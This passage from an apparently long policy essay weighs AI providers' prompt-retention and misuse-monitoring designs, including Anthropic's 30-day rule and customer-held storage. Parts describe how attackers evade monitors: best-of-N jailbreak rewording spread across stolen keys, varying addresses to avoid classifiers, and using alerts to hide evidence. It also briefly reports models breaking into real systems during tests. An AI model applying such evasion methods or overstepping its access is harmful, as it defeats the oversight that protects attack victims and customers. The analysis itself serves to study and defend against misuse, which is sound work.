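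**Remote attestation.** A protected area is of little use if the customer doesn't know what program is running inside it. With remote attestation, the processor calculates a short fingerprint of the program, called a hash, and signs it with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer's key service releases the decryption key only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches one the customer has approved. If an engineer adds a line that copies conversations elsewhere, the fingerprint changes and the program cannot decrypt anything.

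Attestation proves which program is running, but someone still has to establish that the program is safe. If the provider published its monitor, customers could inspect it, but so could attackers looking for a way past it. An independent auditor could instead examine the program privately and vouch for its fingerprint. A provider that discovers a new jailbreak may want to change its monitor within hours, but each change needs a new approval. The provider could avoid the delay by leaving the monitoring model's instructions out of the fingerprint, but then an employee might instruct the model to quote customers' text in its alerts.

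Anthropic has confirmed that EFS uses the first of these methods, in which customers control the storage and keys, and only automated systems on the provider's side can read the text. Its September announcement does not mention confidential computing or attestation. EFS might use them anyway, but a bank can't infer that from the word "sealed".

OpenAI has confirmed less about the mechanism, though it has a team working on these techniques. In the abstract for the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that confidential computing and attestation can give stronger guarantees than a policy can. Tetali lists trust boundaries, software updates, incidents and appeals among the remaining challenges. The abstract does not mention PSP, and OpenAI's August preview does not name either technique, so neither shows that PSP uses them.

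All these methods protect the text while the monitor processes it. The model also has to process the text, and it runs on servers belonging to the provider or its cloud partner. A customer who wanted hardware protection against the provider's staff would need it on those servers too. Otherwise, a dishonest administrator could try to copy prompts as they arrived.

### Patterns that cross several customers

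EFS and PSP should be well placed to detect "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords a forbidden request, perhaps hundreds of times, until a version gets through. Anthropic gives detecting these attacks as one of its reasons for storing text. If all the versions come from one bank's account, the monitor can compare them in that bank's store.

But suppose an attacker has stolen keys from 20 companies and sends ten variations through each, so that no company's store contains more than ten. To recognise the attack, software would have to take some information out of each store and compare it with the others. Anthropic says that EFS was designed to allow monitoring "across time and accounts", but did not specify in its September announcement whether those accounts can belong to different customers. OpenAI mentions attackers who coordinate across accounts, but does not explain whether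 PSP compares text from different customers.

Each way of detecting misuse without the provider holding the data weakens either detection or privacy. The monitor could share only hashes of the prompts, but changing one word would change the hash, so reworded prompts would not match. It could share embeddings, the lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. Similar prompts could then be matched, but the prompts themselves might be recovered. In 2023, researchers at Cornell recovered most short texts exactly from their embeddings. The comparison could instead take place in a protected processor that released only a list of suspicious accounts, but each company would have to agree to have its text compared with other companies' text.

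The provider can link some accounts without any of this. Their requests may come from the same internet address, or several customers may report stolen keys in the same week. Under plain ZDR, Anthropic also keeps classifier results, and if it does the same under EFS, it could notice 20 accounts triggering the same classifier on the same day. A careful attacker would vary the addresses and try not to trigger the classifiers, so Anthropic would probably be less able to link such accounts under EFS than if it stored the text itself.

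### When someone steals a key

Suppose a thief finds one of the bank's API keys in a supplier's system and uses it to attack a retailer. The thief's conversations go into the bank's store along with those of the bank's developers. The monitor detects activity unlike the account's usual traffic and creates a Safety Case.

The bank has good reason to act on it, because the thief is spending the bank's money and investigators may trace the attack to the bank's account. Unlike Anthropic, the bank can check which program normally uses the key and whether any employee was working at the time, and it can ask its own security team whether it had arranged a test. A reviewer at Anthropic who read the same conversations might have to guess whether the user was a thief or a hired tester. For this kind of misuse, EFS may well work better than having the provider review the text.

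The bank might be slow to respond. If the alert arrives on Friday night and nobody opens it until Monday, the thief has a whole weekend, in which an agent can do a great deal. PSP partly addresses this, because OpenAI also learns that something serious has happened and could suspend the key. Anthropic could achieve much the same by automatically pausing a key if nobody opened a severe case within a few hours, but its September announcement describes no such rule.

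If the thief had broken into the bank's cloud account as well as stealing the API key, they could delete the stored conversations and the Safety Case. The bank can guard against this by keeping these files in a separate account or by blocking all deletions for a fixed period. If Anthropic stored the conversations for 30 days, its copy would survive a break-in at the bank.

An agent that exceeds its instructions is a similar case, because the bank doesn't want an agent breaking into its databases any more than Anthropic does. A dishonest employee is usually a similar case too, as long as the alert goes to someone else. If that employee runs the security team, the bank is in much the same position as a customer that is itself dishonest.

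### When the customer is the suspect

Suppose a security company uses Fable to hack its clients' competitors, and its directors know. Under EFS, the Safety Case goes to the people responsible. They can ignore it, delete the conversations and use the alert to work out what gave them away. Laws against money laundering deal with a similar danger. An American bank that reports a suspicious transaction to the government is forbidden to tell the customer, who could then move the money or destroy the evidence.

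Anthropic's September announcement does not discuss cases where the customer itself is the suspect. It describes the system as a way to help companies that already monitor their own employees. That focus is reasonable for the banks that helped design the system, since a large bank is unlikely to direct a hacking campaign.

Anthropic also has some protection against dishonest customers because it decides who is eligible for EFS. Its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that filling in the form does not guarantee access. Vetting should exclude a shell company that criminals have just set up, but it would be less effective against an established firm with a legitimate business, such as an AI developer that wanted to train its own model on Claude's answers. Anthropic might catch that firm from billing records, because distillation takes many requests, but a small hacking operation inside a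 busy account would be harder to detect.

EFS leaves the real-time classifiers in place, so a dishonest customer still has to get past them, and Anthropic can rely on them whatever the customer does with its alerts. But Anthropic loses its independent view of campaigns whose individual requests look harmless, and it introduced the 30-day rule because of those campaigns.

Several changes could restore some of that without returning the text to Anthropic. The provider could refuse further requests if the monitor lost access to the store. Anthropic's API already rejects calls to Fable 5 from an organisation that has not set up the required retention. A similar check could block requests from a customer that withdrew its key or deleted files early.

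The provider could also keep a hash of every stored conversation. Each would take 32 bytes, so a million would fit in 32 megabytes. If the customer later produced a conversation as evidence, the provider could hash it and see whether anyone had changed it. The hashes would also show that something was missing, though the provider could not recover deleted text from them.

Sending the provider a limited signal, as PSP does, addresses the problem more directly, because a dishonest customer can't stop OpenAI from learning of a severe alert by ignoring its own copy. But OpenAI then has to decide how to respond without reading the customer's data. As an invented example, if one customer in 10,000 is dishonest, and the monitor sends a severe alert about 80% of dishonest customers and one in 1,000 honest ones, then 10,000 customers would produce about ten false alerts and an average of 0.8 true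 ones. Only about 7% of severe alerts would concern a dishonest customer, so OpenAI could not fairly close accounts based on the alerts alone.

OpenAI would have to ask the customer for an explanation. An honest software company could send the conversations and show within a day that it did nothing wrong, while a dishonest one could refuse or send an edited version. An honest law firm might also have to refuse, because the conversations belong to its clients, and its refusal would look much like the dishonest company's to OpenAI. The customers with the best reasons for wanting ZDR may therefore be least able to use the appeal process.

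For these cases, the customer and provider could agree in advance on an outside reviewer, perhaps a law firm with technical staff, that would be bound to secrecy and could open the stored conversations only after a severe alert. The reviewer would tell the provider only whether misuse had occurred. It would need its own access to the store, under a key that the customer could not withdraw alone, so that a dishonest customer could not block the review. Some customers would reject this because an outsider could again read their text, but the reviewer would read only the conversations behind the alert and, unlike the provider, would not be a supplier that might compete with them.

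## Is misuse the real reason, and is it a sufficient one?

Anthropic's motives and its rule should be judged separately, because it may sincerely want to catch misuse and still have chosen a rule that does more harm than good, or it may have chosen a sensible rule for partly selfish reasons. The evidence about its motives is fairly reassuring, although it probably also has a commercial reason. The rule is harder to defend, because in September 2026 Anthropic exempted some customers from a requirement it had called essential in August.

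### What else might Anthropic want?

One suspicion is that Anthropic wants to train its models on business customers' text. In 2025 it decided to train on consumers' chats unless they opted out, which Palmer, in *Anthropic's privacy pivot*, called a "stunning reversal" for a company that had presented itself as the private alternative to ChatGPT. The change did not apply to business customers, but Anthropic could later change their default too.

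However, Anthropic has promised not to train on enterprise data without permission. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) reports that in June the company also promised to use the stored text only for safety. Anthropic could make these promises easily, but it would lose a lot by breaking them.

Anthropic's later conduct is better evidence. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the text sits in the customer's own storage, and nobody may train on it. If Anthropic had introduced the rule to collect training data, it probably would not have built a free system that left it without the data. Sophia, reporting for Reuters on 20 August, cited a source who said the new system had been in development for months. That leaves little time for Anthropic to have wanted the text in June and then given up when customers objected. The same evidence counts against the suspicion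 that Anthropic wanted to study what its customers were building.

Protection against distillation is a more plausible second motive. Anthropic already tries to make Fable's answers less useful for training a rival model. According to ai.rud.is, customers see only a summary of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, paraphrases many of the notes Fable writes between actions. Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on the altered text. Those models gained less skill at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust". Stored prompts would give it another way to find people copying its model.

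Catching those who copy Claude protects the public from copies without safeguards, and it also protects Anthropic's sales. Both interests support the same rule, so we can't tell from the rule alone which matters more to Anthropic. The design of EFS suggests that Anthropic did not mainly want to catch copiers, because the alerts go to the customer, and a firm that was copying Claude would receive the warning about itself. However, Anthropic can try to keep copiers out by choosing who is eligible for EFS.

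Anthropic might also want records to limit its legal liability, since they could help it show that it had taken reasonable care if someone used Fable in a serious attack. This motive is plausible for a company that Forrester described in June as about to go public. But stored text could also hurt Anthropic in court if the victim's lawyers showed that it had held evidence of the attack for three weeks without noticing.

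### How much does Anthropic's warning about lost business prove?

Anthropic warned in its August Risk Report, quoted by Axios, that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success". This is some evidence that the company believes its own argument, because companies rarely impose a rule that drives away customers unless they expect to gain something from it.

The warning would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had expected to lose customers indefinitely. By the time it published the report, it had apparently spent months working on a system that would win many of them back. Announcing a sacrifice could also improve its reputation. thezvi notes that the same report lists the retention policy among the benefits of having Anthropic develop frontier models.

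OpenAI's position is harder to explain away. It agreed that misuse across many requests was a serious problem and started building its own way to detect it, even though it stood to win business by saying otherwise.

Outsiders have little information with which to confirm either company's account. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* noted in August that neither company had disclosed the criteria it uses to decide what counts as a cyberattack or "unsafe". A broad definition would let a provider examine more text without breaking any promise. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, had the authority to request an outside review of the Risk Report but, according to thezvi, did not.

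Misuse is probably Anthropic's main reason, and protection from copying is probably a real but secondary one. That doesn't settle whether misuse is a good enough reason. A rule that burdens innocent people should help achieve its purpose, be necessary for it, apply to the right cases, and do more good than harm.

### Does storing the text help?

Security teams have kept records for decades for much the same reason Anthropic gives. Companies usually log activity on their own networks because a single login or file transfer seldom reveals an intruder. ai.rud.is says the reasoning behind the 30-day rule is the standard argument for keeping such logs, once the language about AI is removed. It finds stolen keys a more convincing reason for the rule than weapons, because the stored text may protect the customer whose key was stolen.

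The comparison has a weakness. A company that logs its own network decides what to keep, searches the logs itself and suffers if they leak. Under the June rule, Anthropic decided what to keep and searched the logs, but the customer would have suffered much of the harm from a leak. Customers can therefore reasonably ask for more proof than a security chief would need before logging their own company's network, even though this difference doesn't make the logs less useful for catching criminals.

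Anthropic's past investigations and the experiments on distributed attacks both indicate that stored text helps. They do not show how often stored text has stopped an attack on or through Fable that the classifiers would have missed. The rule therefore serves its purpose to some extent, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much.

### Is it necessary for the provider to hold the text?

Anthropic's announcement of EFS is the best argument that misuse is not a sufficient reason to retain customers' data. In it, Anthropic promises customers the privacy they had under zero data retention (ZDR) along with the best available detection of misuse. If that description is accurate, Anthropic can get the detection it wants without holding their text.

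Anthropic can fairly reply that EFS did not exist in June, when the company had to release Fable with the tools it had or delay it for these customers. It can also fairly reply that EFS relies on the customer to investigate its own alerts, which is no use if the customer is the one misusing the model. Once EFS works, storage by the provider is hard to justify for a company that Anthropic has vetted, but the case for it is much stronger for a customer Anthropic knows little about.

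The temporary return of ZDR is harder to reconcile with misuse as the reason for retention. Within a month of calling 30-day retention "essential", Anthropic offered eligible customers Fable with no stored copy, saying it wanted to make the transition to EFS smooth.

The company could defend the exception on the grounds that it covers only customers the company has chosen. According to its page on Covered Models, the company may also withdraw the exception if someone misuses it. By September, the company also had some experience of Fable in use and had found no cyberattacks on the model. A requirement may be essential for customers as a whole and still allow a few low-risk exceptions.

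This defence works less well for stolen keys, because approving a bank for ZDR does not make its keys harder to steal. A thief could use a stolen key to access Fable, and nobody would have a record of the unflagged requests unless the bank kept its own logs. Anthropic evidently considered this risk acceptable for a few months. If so, requiring the same bank to accept storage over the summer had probably reduced the risk only modestly.

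### Does the rule cover the right models and customers?

The cyberattacks in Anthropic's September threat report all used models outside the rule, so the rule seems to cover the wrong models. A provider could reply that it shouldn't wait for a disaster on its strongest model before monitoring it. Older models also add less danger, because an attacker who loses access to one can probably find something comparable elsewhere. And exempting them lets hospitals and law firms use them without data retention. If Anthropic required storage for every model, some of these customers would move to a rival that kept nothing, and Anthropic would lose even the limited monitoring its classifiers provide.

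These are good reasons to start with the strongest models, but they also imply that a model should eventually come off the list, since Fable 5 will not always be much more capable than the alternatives. Anthropic says it will update the list as designations change, but it gives no test for removing a model, and all six models it has designated are still there. Reviewing the list every six months to check whether attackers could get similar help from an unmonitored model would fit the reasoning better.

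Anthropic could also widen or narrow the 30-day rule without crossing any threshold it had set in advance. Offensive hacking is one of the main reasons for the rule, but according to ai.rud.is, it is not one of the four dangers in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's public framework for managing severe risks, and no threshold in that policy is tied to it.

The June rule treated an unknown start-up and a closely supervised bank alike. This was simple and covered misuse through stolen keys, but it also meant storing a great deal of confidential work from organisations that were unlikely to attack anyone. The eligibility checks Anthropic introduced in September suggest that it can distinguish between customers.

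### Is the gain worth the cost?

If storing a customer's text stops an attack, most of the benefit goes to the intended victim, who may never have heard of the customer. The customer pays for the legal work and carries the risk of a leak. Given the choice, most customers would therefore refuse storage even if it were worth having for society overall. This is the best argument for making it compulsory. But the patients and clients whose details appear in the prompts also carry some of the risk, without being asked.

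Anthropic's estimates for biological weapons show how uncertain the total is. According to thezvi's summary of the Risk Report, the chance that a well-resourced group develops and releases a new biological weapon could be anywhere from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Anthropic also calculates that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 implies expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If that figure is $200 billion, the event itself would cost $20 trillion.

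Now suppose that stored prompts reduced the danger by 1%, a figure invented for this example. The annual benefit is then

chance per year × $20 trillion × 0.01

At 1 in 50 per decade, or 0.2% a year, this comes to $400 million. At 1 in 20,000 per decade, it is $1 million. If 5,000 organisations each spent $20,000 a year complying with the rule, the cost would be $100 million. The rule could therefore be worth four times its cost or one hundredth of its cost, depending on which probability is right.

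Anthropic thinks a new weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, which would multiply both benefits by ten. But it judges that its models can't yet replace the specialists such a weapon would require, so even a 1% reduction may be an overestimate. thezvi considers the high estimate of the danger too low. The calculation also leaves out cyberattacks, which are more likely but less destructive, and the harm from a leak.

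Nobody can settle the question from these numbers, but we can see from them why sensible people disagree about the rule. Someone who worries mainly about a rare catastrophe can accept a large, certain harm for a small reduction in risk, while someone who thinks the catastrophe is unlikely will see a month of clients' files stored for almost no benefit. Better evidence about how much stored text helps would narrow that disagreement, even if estimates of the danger still differed widely.

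### Can attackers simply go elsewhere?

The benefit also shrinks if attackers can avoid the monitoring. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, wrote that the NCSC largely blamed hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks, originally made for people hired to test a company's defences, let a model plan and carry out the steps of an attack.

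Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers. No provider sees the prompts, so the 30-day rule has no effect on people who do this. The NCSC added that the attackers weren't exploiting new kinds of weakness, which suggests that many of them don't need the best model available. Anthropic similarly found, in its September threat report, that free frameworks such as PentAGI reproduce much of the tooling behind the state-linked espionage campaign it had disclosed in November 2025.

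Illegal resellers presumably sell access to commercial models through stolen keys or accounts opened under false names, so the requests still pass through a provider's systems. Comparing requests could help the provider find these accounts. Monitoring is therefore useful against this route, but not against the other one in the NCSC's report.

Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* warns that sophisticated groups may choose open models or other providers to escape Anthropic's monitoring. In an earlier assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC expected only the most capable states to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations. The NCSC judged it almost certain that most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

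How much this matters depends on how good the alternatives are. ai.rud.is states, as an opinion and without citing a test, that models as capable as Mythos 5 are already freely available, and names GLM 5.3. If that is right, monitoring Fable mostly moves attackers to other models. If the open models are weaker, an attacker who avoids Fable loses some ability, and the public benefits even if nobody catches the attacker.

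Software makers can use that gap to fix many flaws while only a few monitored models can find and exploit them at the highest level, before everyone has such a model. There is some evidence of this. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, while no comparable rise in attacks had yet appeared. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that by November some large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in one update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month.

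But the head start may have been short, since the NCSC now dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Many organisations also install patches slowly. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

Even so, the need for time is growing. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) urged every organisation to reassess its risk, and advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes within hours.

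Even so, this reply supports restricting the strongest models more than it supports storing prompts. Most of the delay probably comes from limiting who can use Mythos and from the classifiers on Fable. The 30-day storage rule adds to the delay by shortening how long a successful jailbreak stays useful, and that contribution could be important.

### Why did Anthropic soften the rule?

OpenAI may have affected when Anthropic announced EFS, but it can't have been the original cause of Anthropic's retreat. News of the retreat came out the day after OpenAI promised to keep offering ZDR, but Anthropic could not have consulted more than 100 customers about EFS overnight, and Sophia's source dates that work to months earlier.

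Competition explains the temporary return of ZDR better. Bringing ZDR back required no new technology, so Anthropic could have offered it in June. It did so only after customers could get a similar promise from OpenAI. Without temporary ZDR, customers would have had to wait until late autumn for EFS. The timing is suggestive, but it would also fit Anthropic having become more confident in its classifiers over the summer.

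Customers had pressured Anthropic from the start. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* linked the planned change to businesses' objections, as the title indicates. Constellation Research wrote in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* that Anthropic had "caught flack" for the rule, and considered ZDR and a better price the big win for customers in the September release.

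The number of sales lost because of the rule is hard to estimate. Many businesses reportedly declined to use Fable 5, and thezvi mentions a relatively low adoption rate. But Fable was also expensive, and Anthropic said in September that it was responding to complaints about price and safeguards as well as retention. Nobody outside the company can separate these causes without sales figures for customers with and without ZDR.

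Anthropic had predicted that the rule would hurt its business "especially if competitors do not follow". A bank that wanted a frontier model would have to accept storage if every leading provider required it, but if only one did, the bank could go to another provider. The stricter provider would then lose the sale without necessarily preventing any misuse. Each provider therefore has a reason to relax its rule, even if all of them would prefer that everyone kept it.

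In this case monitoring continued despite competition, and the two companies' policies became more alike. Anthropic gave up custody of some customers' text but kept automated searches across requests. OpenAI kept its ZDR promise but began adding such searches for ZDR customers, whose requests had not previously been searched this way. CX Today concluded that business customers were beginning to influence how AI companies design their safety systems, and here that influence seems to have produced a better design than either company started with.

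A voluntary rule is still fragile protection. The next pressure to weaken it may come from customers who dislike the alerts, or from a rival that doesn't monitor across requests at all. thezvi argues that AI companies should need a much stronger reason to loosen safety rules in response to an event they can already foresee, and should sometimes make real sacrifices instead. The comment was about Anthropic's general risk thresholds, but the retention rule shows how hard such restraint is when it means losing customers.

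### Would public rules or outside audits help?

A law that applied to every large provider would remove the advantage a provider gains by monitoring less. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its policy proposals that building resilience requires governments, industry and civil society to act together.

A law requiring all prompts to be stored for 30 days would impose the burden of Anthropic's June rule on all customers before anyone had shown that 30 days was the right period. It would also have prevented EFS if it required the provider to hold the text. A better law might require providers of the most capable models to detect misuse spread over many requests, have independent testers check how well they do it, and leave open who stores the data. Even that law would not make it possible to monitor models that people have already downloaded.

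An outside audit would help most with the question of motive. Auditors could trace whether stored prompts had ever reached a training system or a product team, and compare the access log with the reasons staff gave for opening conversations. They could count how many alerts concerned distillation and how many concerned weapons or hacking. They could also check whether the controls were working. The Next Web reported that, after the eleven-month gap in its biological classifiers, Anthropic thought other unnoticed problems were more likely. Anthropic has planned an independent review of the July incidents in which its models broke into real systems, but those incidents occurred in tests and did not involve customers' stored text.

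Public officials have had mixed success getting answers through letters, which cannot force a company to reply. Members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Anthropic about those incidents in August. A follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar says the company did not fully answer several questions, including which models and dates its search of 141,006 test runs had covered and whether it could now confirm that there had been no other incidents.

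The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has more power. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had demanded documents from both companies, reportedly about their safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC may therefore see internal discussions of why Anthropic adopted the 30-day rule, which would be far better evidence of Anthropic's motives than anything published so far.

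Because the inquiry covers both safeguards and privacy, a provider could be criticized as careless about misuse if it deletes everything, or about confidentiality if it stores everything. The FTC can examine both concerns under its legal tests. It can act against a deceptive practice, such as training on text after promising not to. It can also act against an unfair practice, but only if the practice causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. To apply the unfairness test to stored prompts, the agency would need to estimate how much misuse storing them helps prevent. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and because the FTC usually keeps what it collects confidential, the public may not see that estimate unless the agency brings a case.
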